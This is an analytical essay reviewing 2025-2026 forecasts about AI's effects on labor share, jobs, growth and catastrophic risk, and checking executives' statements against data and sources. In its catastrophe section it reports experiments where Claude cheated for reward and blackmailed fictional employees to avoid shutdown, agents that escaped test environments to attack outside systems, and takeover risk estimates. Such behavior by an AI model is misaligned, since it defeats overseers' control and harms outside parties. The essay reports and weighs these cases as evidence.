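They don't predict when full automation will arrive, so no figure from 2026 could refute them. Trammell has since repeated the argument in an interview with Forethought, a research group.

The economist Brian Albrecht replied within weeks in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but thinks getting to 100% would take far more. Either machines would have to replace people perfectly at every task, or capital would have to keep growing forever. Capital keeps growing only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and provide the return savers want. AI hardware goes out of date quickly. If it loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many there already are. Otherwise the capital share levels off, perhaps at 60%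 or 70%.

The obsolescence argument is weaker than it looks. Old chips lose their value because new ones do more for the same money, so each dollar saved also buys more computing power, and Albrecht admits he doesn't know which effect would be larger. But he is right that 40% is far from 100%, and capital's share of income could stay between the two for decades.

Trammell and Patel call for a steep global tax on capital. Albrecht answers that people would respond by saving less, so firms would have fewer machines and workers would produce and earn less. This objection is serious during the decades when most people still live on wages, but it weakens as wages shrink toward nothing. According to *Dos Capital*, a blog post by thezvi that collects the replies, Tom Holden, another economist, wants to tax consumption instead.

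Its author, who writes mostly about AI, raises a more basic objection by asking why human owners would still control their property if AI did everything better than they do. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, also doubts in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that today's property law would survive such a change. Both points make the essay much less convincing as a forecast, though neither challenges its economics.

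### A record low for workers

Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income (all the income earned in producing the country's output) in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. The other 50.4% includes taxes on production, an allowance for worn-out equipment, and the earnings of the self-employed, so it didn't all go to capital. The headline of Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) isn't quite right, because the 49.6% leaves out what millions of self-employed workers earn.

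Another official measure of labor's share covers businesses outside farming and counts part of what the self-employed earn as labor income. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts it at 66.2% in late 1960, mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, and 53.7% in early 2026. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9% for early 2000. Crosby also reports that corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, so Hinton has been right about profits to date.

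His prediction that most people would get poorer has not come true, at least on average. Hourly pay, adjusted for the prices of what firms sell, equals output per hour multiplied by the labor share. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Feng, 2026) reports Furman's calculation that output per hour has grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. That comes to about 14% by mid-2026. Even if the labor share started at 57%, the top of its recent range, real hourly pay would have risen about 6%, or a little under 1% a year. This is a rough estimate, and pay adjusted for consumer prices may have grown more or less. It is also an average, so a few very high salaries can pull it up.

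The latest figures are worse. The labor share fell from 53.7% to 52.8% in three months, a relative drop of 1.7%. Output per hour would have had to grow at an annual rate of about 7% to keep real hourly pay level, so pay on this measure probably fell that quarter.

### Growth, but not hypergrowth

So far AI has affected the economy mainly through what companies spend on it. Furman estimated in November 2026 that the data-center boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. The spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 point of that went to imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. AI has also driven up share prices, which makes shareholders spend more. Including this effect raises the estimated gain to about 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 points. These numbers come from the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and leave out any gain in productivity.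 Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 0.4 points for 2025.

Many people remember a much bigger number from Furman, who calculated that information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported that October. That figure compares growth in one kind of spending with growth in total output, and doesn't subtract imports. It doesn't measure how the economy would have done without AI, and Furman said at the time that the economy probably would have grown anyway, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

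Amodei's predicted hypergrowth would have to show up in productivity. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the Stanford study of young workers, said that a productivity "liftoff" had begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He describes a J-curve, in which companies' measured productivity falls while they learn to use a new technology and rises later.

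Others see little sign of AI in the productivity data. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that productivity growth of about 2.5% no longer looks like a technology boom once it is adjusted for how hard firms were using their existing equipment and staff. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), concludes that AI's effect has been small and that the recent pickup probably comes from causes that predate generative AI.

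Furman is between the two camps. In July he thought AI accounted for about half a percentage point of the roughly 14% growth in output per hour since 2019. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to around 2.5% a year, below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. He also thinks only about a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI well, so Brynjolfsson may be right about the J-curve. Amodei gave no deadline for his prediction of 10% to 20% growth, so it hasn't failed, but growth is nowhere near that rate.

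### How much of the fall is due to AI?

Most of the fall in labor's share happened before ChatGPT existed. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). From early 2000 to mid-2026 the share fell 11 points. If it was somewhere between 54% and 57% when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, then 7 to 10 of those points had already gone, leaving between 1 and 4 for the years since. (These figures are approximate, because the government revises the series.)

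Sunil (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, attributes the long decline in labor's share to automation, globalization and weaker unions. If σ is below 1, the ordinary growth of capital can't be the cause, because it would have raised labor's share. Something else must then have lowered it by more, and older kinds of automation could have done that by moving whole tasks from people to machines.

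AI could have lowered the labor share since 2022 by replacing workers or by creating profits. Carollo and colleagues found its effects on the labor market small and mixed, so any effect on the share more likely came through profits. The newsletter Import AI reports an estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8% of the economy. If all of that had gone to owners, it would have lowered the labor share by around half a point. The sector has grown since, so the same assumption could give a full point for 2026, but the real effect is smaller because AI companies pay their engineers extremely well.

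AI probably explains less than one point of the 11-point fall in workers' share of income since 2000. Current data can't rule out that it explains a good part of the much smaller fall since late 2022.

The labor share also leaves out the biggest gain AI has brought to owners of capital, because the national accounts don't count rising share prices as income. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in American public companies' value since ChatGPT's release. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. A tax on profits would not capture most of that increase until the profits arrived, but Altman's 2.5% tax on market value would have collected part of it every year.

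## Who retracted a jobs forecast in 2026, and why

Executives who had forecast heavy job losses began to sound more optimistic in mid-2026, while workers' share of American income was falling to a record low. Of the best-known forecasters, only Altman said he had been wrong, although the Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026) treated the shift in tone as a change of mind across the industry.

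| Speaker | When in 2026 | What he said | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | February | AI could create jobs | Change of emphasis |
| Amodei | May 5 | People will do the 10% of a job that AI can't | Change of emphasis |
| Altman | May 26 | "Pretty wrong" about the economy | Retraction |
| Suleyman | June 8 | AI will help with tasks, not replace roles | Reinterpretation |
| Amodei | June | "Decent possibility" of lasting job loss | Partial repetition |
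| Altman | August | Wrong about the speed | Retraction of the timing only |

### Amazon and Ford

Jassy, who runs Amazon, said in 2025 that AI would shrink the company's workforce over the next few years. In February 2026 he talked to CNBC about AI's potential to create jobs, according to ifeng Tech's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. He didn't withdraw the earlier forecast, and the two claims are compatible because Amazon could shrink while other employers grow. Amazon cut 16,000 employees after the 2025 forecast. The cuts could have supported Jassy's prediction, but Amazon said they had nothing to do with AI and that it wanted fewer layers of management and a livelier culture.

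Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, went further than Amodei in 2025, saying that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Tech Brew reports that Ford has since rehired engineers to fix quality problems that automation couldn't. The rehiring isn't a retraction by Farley, because he could regret one round of automation and still expect half of office workers to lose their jobs eventually.

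### Amodei among the bankers

Amodei made his remark about the remaining 10% of a job at an Anthropic event for the financial industry in New York, on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Most later reports left out what else he said there. Lichtenberg, who attended, quotes him as warning at almost the same moment that AI is "moving faster than all these previous technologies", and that straining an economy this much could cause a "big disruption". He also said companies could use AI to do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity". He and Dimon both backed some form of wage support and government-funded retraining, which suggests Amodei still expected people to lose their jobs.

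He had also hedged before. In September 2025 he told an Axios conference that the losses could come faster or slower than he imagined, "or something very different could happen", according to HCAMag's *Anthropic CEO continues to sound alarm over AI's threat to jobs* (2025). He still thought the losses were "likely enough" to be worth a warning.

Before the speech in which he supposedly backed away from his forecast, reporters had also written that he was doing so. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) cited his January essay and wrote that he had "pulled back" and was avoiding specific predictions about the scale of job losses. But that essay did give a specific number, saying that AI "will disrupt" 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs.

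### Altman in Sydney

Three weeks after Amodei's speech, Altman spoke by video to a conference held by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. He said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off". He added that he didn't expect "the kind of jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talk about. This is a retraction, since he named the belief and said it was wrong.

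It is less clear when he had stated that belief in public. Rogelberg calls the Sydney interview a reversal of warnings he gave in June 2025. But in the remark she quotes from that month, made on his brother's podcast, he said "a lot of jobs will go away" and immediately added that people have always been good at finding new things to do. He said he didn't believe they would ever run out of them. The belief he gave up in Sydney seems to have been gloomier than what he had said in public. It was honest of him to volunteer it, though he risked little, because nobody could have held him to a forecast he hadn't published.

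Sam Altman gave a personal reason for changing his mind and cited no employment figures. Claims Journal reports that he had let an AI answer his work messages, signing itself as "Sam's AI", and then went back to answering some of them himself because people care about dealing with a person. His experience is weak evidence about the job market, because people who write to the head of OpenAI want to hear from him in particular, while hardly anyone minds who processes their insurance claim.

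Soon afterwards he gave CNBC a better argument, that the companies he knew of that used AI most were also hiring most. This agrees with the study of Ramp's customers but has the same weakness, which is that thriving companies can afford both AI and new staff.

In August he gave a different explanation. On a podcast quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, he said he had expected "much more disruption" very soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, with the software business "up for grabs right away". He said he had been wrong about the speed because "the economy just has so much inertia" and people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way.

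The two explanations have different consequences for workers. Some jobs are permanently safe if customers want to deal with a person, but only temporarily safe if customers are just slow to change their habits. In August Altman suggested that the slow pace would make the transition "smoother", so he apparently still expects one. Tetlock's experts defended their forecasts in a similar way, saying they were right about what would happen but wrong about when. Altman's position is close to a date shift, although it doesn't include a new date.

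Altman also complained that people building AI had frightened the public by saying that "50% of the jobs are going to go away in the next year". If he meant Amodei's forecast, he misquoted it badly, since it was about entry-level office jobs and allowed up to five years. In the quotations, Altman mostly blames other people for making AI seem scary, although the Windows Central headline has him lamenting that he had done so himself.

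### Suleyman's clarification

Suleyman said in February that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. In a podcast released on June 8, he explained that he expected AI to help office workers complete tasks rather than replace their roles (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A 'Jobs Apocalypse'*).

This only partly matches what he first said. He did talk about tasks in February, so people who heard a forecast of mass layoffs read more into it than he said. But "fully automated" is a much stronger claim than "helped". If software fully automates most of an accountant's tasks, the accountant no longer does those tasks and can't be helped with them. His original deadline is August 2027, and the forecast should be judged then by its original wording.

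Mousicos counts Amodei among the leaders who had backtracked, and says Amodei had forecast that AI could wipe out "all white-collar jobs". This exaggerates both the original claim and the retreat from it.

### What Amodei wrote in June

Amodei's fullest statement of the year on jobs was in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that he wasn't trying to be a "prophet of doom" and that lasting job loss was something to prevent. He expected AI to create opportunities too, citing teams of a few people who had built businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. But he saw a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and thought this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI copies human thinking so broadly.

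In a footnote he took back much of the reassurance he had given the bankers. He wrote that the usual ways an economy adapts, including the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage, "may be overwhelmed by the pace of the technology". He therefore wanted the government to give employers tax incentives to keep staff, and to make up the difference when displaced workers take lower-paid jobs. He accepted that such policies would be costly and inefficient.

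In a later article, Lichtenberg says Amodei moderated his position in May and "reescalated" in June. The full texts suggest that Amodei's position changed less than that. In the June footnote, he repeats the point about speed he had made on stage with Dimon, so he may have held the same view all along and put the hopeful part first when talking to banks.

But he didn't exactly repeat his 2025 forecast. In the essay's labor section, he leaves out the loss of half of entry-level jobs, the unemployment rate of 10% to 20% and the deadline. His new claim is more pessimistic in one respect, because a two-year spike in unemployment could satisfy the old forecast but wouldn't be "enduring". It is otherwise vaguer. A "decent possibility" could mean 15% or 50%, and readers can't tell whether he still believes the original numbers. He hasn't withdrawn them, so the forecast still stands, with its deadline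 of May 2030.

### An old interview with new dates

News articles in autumn 2026 drew on an interview Anthropic's CEO had given months earlier, which made it seem that he had repeated the numbers several times. On November 3, Ishtiaque (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, reported the warning again and attributed it to a Fox News interview of May 19, 2026. Three weeks later, Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, used a phrase from the same interview.

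The interview is from May 2025. Fox News lists it under May 29, among stories about Andrew Cuomo leading the 2025 race for mayor of New York. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* was already quoting it in April 2026, a month before its supposed date. In the interview, Amodei puts AI at about the level of "a smart college student", which fits the models of early 2025 much better than those of late 2026. The wrong date probably comes from a wire story that Asianet Newsable ran as news on May 19, 2026, under the title *AI could trigger 'serious employment crisis', warns Anthropic CEO*.

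His wording in the interview was also more cautious than the headlines. He said he wouldn't be surprised if "we start to see big effects" in one to five years. By October 2026 this had become a supposed quotation that half of entry-level lawyers, consultants and finance professionals "will be completely wiped out", which *Recent college graduates just had their worst September since 2014* (Mark, 2026) took from a social media post.

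A reader who trusted the false date would count five years from it and score Amodei's forecast in May 2031, a year too late. The false date also makes him look erratic, as if he had reassured the bankers on May 5 and predicted an employment crisis on Fox two weeks later.

Anthropic itself publicized new numbers that autumn. In September, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) described three levels of disruption that the company had outlined, with a headline figure of one in five white-collar jobs gone in four years. This is a scenario, so it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, but it isn't obviously milder than Amodei's forecast. If entry-level posts make up less than 40% of white-collar jobs, losing a fifth of all white-collar jobs is a bigger loss than losing half of the entry-level ones.

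### Did they notice something in the data?

PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions* quotes David Autor, an MIT economist who studies technology and work, on two possible reasons for the change of tone. The executives may have noticed that the labor market wasn't "imploding" as fast as they expected, or realized that it was "simply bad business" to say their products would wreck the economy.

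The labor market can't explain why they changed their tone that spring in particular. US unemployment was 4.2% in both May 2025 and June 2026. The Stanford study's employment gap for young people in exposed jobs, the workers Altman had in mind, widened from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026. Employers were also blaming AI more often. It was the most commonly cited reason for US job cuts in July, according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026).

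Still, Altman may have changed his mind because the job losses he had been expecting since 2023 kept failing to happen. The best support for this explanation comes from the companies that buy AI. In the consultancy EY's surveys of chief executives, the share who thought AI investment would reduce headcount fell from 46% in January 2025 to 24% that December (EY, 2026). By May 2026 it was 20%. Most of the drop had therefore happened five months before Altman spoke in Sydney, which suggests that AI's buyers became less worried before its sellers did.

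The last of those figures may not be comparable with the others. In its May press release, EY described the 20% as executives who expected less *hiring* and dated the 46% to 2024. News reports described both figures as the share of executives who expected major job losses, but neither press release described them that way. Companies that hire less may not cut any jobs, and those that do may cut only a few.

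Other surveys found a similar mood. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that because of AI, 9% of chief executives at large US companies planned to cut staff in 2026 and 55% expected to hire more. Finance chiefs in another survey expected to lose about 502,000 jobs out of 125 million that year, or 0.4%. But executives have reasons to sound reassuring about their own staff. Around the time Meta was laying off about 8,000 people, Mark Zuckerberg said that "in theory there should be more jobs in the future" if companies raise people's productivity faster than they automate.

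### Public anger and nervous customers

Autor's other explanation, that the warnings were bad for business, could apply to the public, to customers or to investors.

The public was worried. In a CBS News and YouGov poll in August 2026, 61% of American adults expected AI to mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, and 21% expected more. In a June Pew poll, 73% of people under 30 said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades. Both polls came after the May interviews, so they aren't evidence that the worry caused the change. But Altman suggested it was on his mind when he complained in August that AI leaders had "not done a very good job" of explaining the technology.

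In June, Amodei "completely" rejected the idea that AI needs better marketing. He wrote that people are worried because they correctly see that the risks are real. Concern about public opinion therefore explains Altman's change of tone much better than Amodei's.

The audience plausibly explains Amodei's remarks in May, but not Altman's. Both men were talking to banks, which are big customers for AI and don't like to be told that they will soon fire their junior staff. Amodei talked to banks about creativity and extra output, and a month later he wrote to policymakers about wage insurance and basic income. That isn't dishonest if he believes both messages. But Altman was also talking to bankers in July 2025, when he said that entire classes of jobs would go away.

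### Were they getting ready to sell shares?

The most popular explanation in the press was money. Rogelberg's headline described both men as walking back their prophecies "as they eye blockbuster IPOs" (initial public offerings, a company's first sale of shares to the public). Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* made the same connection.

When Altman spoke in Sydney, Reuters had just reported that OpenAI would file confidentially for a listing within weeks, perhaps at a valuation of $1 trillion. The timing is weak evidence that the listing influenced what he said, because a listing had been expected for so long that almost anything he said about jobs would have come shortly before it. Reports of that valuation went back to October 2025, and he had begun to play down job losses by February 2026, when he accused companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, or blaming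 AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Amodei does not seem to have been softening his message for investors. He renewed the jobs warning in June. In September he called for slower AI development, as PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported, and Anthropic filed to go public on October 26.

There is an answer to this, which is that frightening forecasts can help to sell shares. A machine that can do half of the junior office work in America is worth far more than one that tidies up people's emails. Critics had been making this accusation for some time under the name "doom marketing". The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous". (Amodei would call that idea ridiculous too, since he never said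 half of *all* jobs.)

If Amodei's warnings and reassurances are both marketing, though, nothing he could say would count against the theory. Commercial pressure surely affects what both he and Altman say, but to test whether it explains a particular change, a critic would have to say beforehand which message investors want to hear. On the evidence so far, the coming listing may well have made Altman more willing to admit his mistake in public, but it doesn't explain what Amodei did.

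The critics also have financial interests in AI. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, argued in June that forecasts like Amodei's don't hold up, and that AI will change entry-level work without eliminating it, according to Fore (2026). Amazon had agreed to invest billions in Anthropic. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that the people building AI are so close to it that they "lose perspective".

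David Solomon of Goldman Sachs has consistently argued since late 2025 that the panic was overblown. He points out that American civilian employment has grown 145% since 1962. That is about 1.4% a year over 64 years, but Amodei is worried about what could happen in five. That period also included several recessions in which millions of people lost their jobs. None of these critics has a strong answer to Amodei's argument that AI is moving too fast for the usual recovery to keep up.

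### Was it too early to retract?

Altman took back his expectation four years before Amodei's deadline, and he said the risk "still may" materialize. Whether he overreacted depends on how much one year with little disruption should change a forecast.

Suppose someone in May 2025 gave a 30% chance that US unemployment would reach 10% by May 2030. If unemployment rose as fast as it did in the 2007 recession, the rise would have to start by about March 2028. If it was equally likely to start in any of those 34 months, there was a 65% chance of no rise in the first 12, even if the forecast was right. If no crisis was coming, a quiet year was close to certain. By Bayes' theorem, the 30% should then have fallen to about 22% by May 2026, and to about 16% by December. A drop of that size justifies a milder warning, but not dropping the warning altogether.

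Altman had more to explain, because he had expected disruption soon after GPT-4. Three years later, the models were far better, but most office workers still had their jobs. He was right to say he had misjudged the speed, though he could have said so earlier.

His new forecast has weaker support. He set no end date when he said "I don't think we're going to have the kind of jobs apocalypse", so the forecast covers the models of 2030 as well as those of 2026. He based it on three years in which AI could do parts of most jobs but almost no job in full. If inertia is the real reason, as he said in August, we can learn little from those years about what happens once AI can do the whole job. If he is wrong, his reassurance would also do harm, because governments that believe him will have less reason to get unemployment insurance ready.

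Neither man has given a probability. Altman's remarks in Sydney could mean that he thinks the chance of a jobs crisis has fallen from 60% to 40%, or from 20% to 2%. It is much easier to hold Peter McCrory to his July 2026 forecast that AI won't noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

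## Catastrophe warnings in 2025 and 2026

While AI executives softened their job forecasts, warnings about catastrophe became more urgent, and more of them included dates. Only a few of those dates have passed. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI until late 2024, gave the best-known one. In 2025 he asked when AI would have capabilities that "could cause a very serious incident", meaning billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, and wrote that the answer "seems to be this year". Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marked this "Likely false".

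Brundage predicted only that AI would be capable of causing the incident, not that it would happen. A capability can exist for years before anyone uses it, so the lack of an incident in 2025 doesn't prove him wrong. Better evidence comes from Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that models were "likely now approaching the point" where, without safeguards, they could guide a science graduate with no biology degree through making a biological weapon. If they were still approaching that point in January, Brundage was wrong about biology, though perhaps only by months.

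The prediction market question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is easier to score. It requires $1 billion of damage directly caused by an AI system's actions, and counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths would be enough. In July 2025, traders gave this a 15% chance by the end of 2025 and 34% by the end of 2026. No such incident came to light in 2025, so the first forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.02.

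Rob Toews, a venture capitalist, predicted that "the first real AI safety incident" would occur in 2025. In October 2025, traders on the market *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* gave that a 40% chance. The forecast is a poor test because "real" is vague and the market's rules let Toews decide whether it had come true.

The most detailed warning of 2025 was AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with one ending in which AI wipes out humanity. In early 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checked the scenario's numbers for 2025 and put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events predicted for 2025 to 2027 would take until the summer of 2029. AI progress sped up in mid-2026, after the grading, so the delay may turn out shorter.

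### Hacking, biology and disobedience

Most extinction warnings depend on claims about what AI would be able to do first, and three of those claims are now checkable.

Brundage was also the lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that looked about five years ahead and warned that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and more effective. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI-led attacks had already happened outside the laboratory, some of them large and some for state espionage. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, includes a comment by the security researcher Dawn Song that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. The 2018 warning was right, though the attacks came a little later than it forecast. No AI-led attack is known to have shut down a whole country's power, banks or hospitals.

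Amodei warned in July 2023 that AI would help people make biological weapons within a couple of years. In his January 2026 essay, he reported that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The absolute chance of success may still be small, since tripling a 1% chance gives 3%, but the increase would matter a great deal if many people tried.

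Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help. Amodei thinks the best objection to his warning is that people who want to kill at random are rarely patient enough for months of careful work. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes possible, but expects the danger to add up over several years and millions of users. So the lack of an attack so far fits his view about as well as it fits the sceptics'.

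Anthropic also runs filters that block answers about such weapons, which account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. If the filters work, they prevent the event that would prove the warning right, but in this case the company can at least say what it did and how much it spent.

The third claim is that AI systems would act against their instructions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei and Paul Christiano wrote with others, described how a system rewarded for a high score might cheat to get it. In later experiments Claude did cheat, and it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. Critics call such experiments entrapment. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that one of the worst results came from Anthropic's real training environments.

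In 2026 AI agents at more than one company also left their test environments and attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents are much better evidence than the blackmail experiments, because nobody staged them. But according to Amodei, the most serious one hurt nobody and did little economic damage. No one has seen an AI system keep doing serious harm after people try to stop it.

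All three predictions were right about the direction. This makes extinction warnings only somewhat more believable, because people who think AI will be dangerous but manageable expected the same three things. The warnings would look much weaker if the predictions had failed.

### Amodei and the case for slowing down

In his January essay Amodei called the idea of stopping "or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he didn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop. He hoped at most for "a slight moderation", which he thought possible if democracies kept a lead of a few years by denying their rivals advanced chips. At home he wanted to begin with laws that make companies disclose risks.

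By June, Amodei was proposing further measures, including compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and government power to block unsafe ones (*Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, 2026).

Amodei changed his mind about speed in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If unchecked, this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason was the incident with OpenAI's agents. He thought that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could have caused a catastrophe, and he feared that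 in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones. He thought that even a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk. He still believed a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compared studying them then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

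In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI that builds AI, and rules to pace the most advanced models. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

In eight months, Amodei became more alarmed and went from considering a slowdown untenable to considering it necessary, though he never supported stopping. His change of mind was more principled than most because he had written in January that much stronger action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", and in September he said which evidence had convinced him.

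But neither of his reasons answers the argument he treated as decisive in January. Faster progress and misbehaving agents make a slowdown more desirable, but they don't make China any more likely to join it. On that objection he offers only thin reasons for hope, such as the incident hotline that the White House has since set up with China, and his view that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing.

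It is harder to tell whether his estimate of the risk has changed. He last gave a number in September 2025, when he repeated his estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. In January 2026 he wrote that "our odds are good". In November he rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and said that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He did not withdraw or raise the 25% estimate in either of these later statements.

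The date and the type of danger did change. In January, biology was "by far" the kind of misuse that worried him most, and he thought defenders might keep up with AI-led hacking. In September, his one dated warning was about a cyberattack by AI agents that no criminal had sent.

### Christiano's three years

Christiano's warnings became more urgent at about the same time. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and thought people could make it safe. But in September, as he was joining the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

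In November Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and anyone trying to stop them is as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die. Wells's subheading, which says AI "will probably kill most of us", is stronger than Christiano's opening remarks. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, adds that Christiano saw "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months".

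A week later, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers went full speed ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) makes this sound more exact than it was. Measured in ratios, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so an estimate of 5% would also be "more like" 10% than 1%.

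He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If takeover requires superintelligence, and the chance of takeover on that path is above 10%, he must think a takeover would follow superintelligence more than 30% of the time. This is compatible with his lower 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that most humans would die, because a takeover needn't kill most people. He has changed his forecast of when the danger will arrive much more than his view of how bad it would be. One of his reasons was that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

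Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months. Otherwise, if they slowed down later for safety, a rival country could steal the methods and get ahead. This proposal addresses Amodei's January objection more directly than Amodei does, because it tries to remove the reason slowing down is risky. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

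### Hope, dissent and a conditional

Hinton has sounded both more hopeful and more worried. In December 2025 he argued that people could be safe if developers gave AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). By June 2026 he was warning that beings much smarter than people would arrive soon (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*). Field writes that at the November lectures Hinton conceded that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. The maternal idea is a research goal, so Hinton did not retract his 10% to 20% estimate by proposing it.

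Yoshua Bengio has better grounds for his optimism. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. He said in January 2026 that this work had made him much more hopeful about a technical solution. His hope depends on the design working and on companies choosing it over agents they can sell today.

Yudkowsky and Soares had no such hope. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, repeated Yudkowsky's conditional warning, again without a date, and called for a worldwide ban on building superhuman AI. (When Yudkowsky replied in 2025 to talk of humanity having five years left with "Wow, that's a lot of time", he said he was partly joking, so that doesn't count as a deadline.)

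Amodei criticized the reasoning behind such claims in January. He said pessimists treat a vague argument, that seeking power helps with almost any goal, as proof. In his view, they assume an AI system will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, while real models pick up a jumble of humanlike motives from their training. His criticism is a good reason to doubt a 95% chance of doom but a much weaker reason for comfort, and he himself says that strange motives could end in disaster too.

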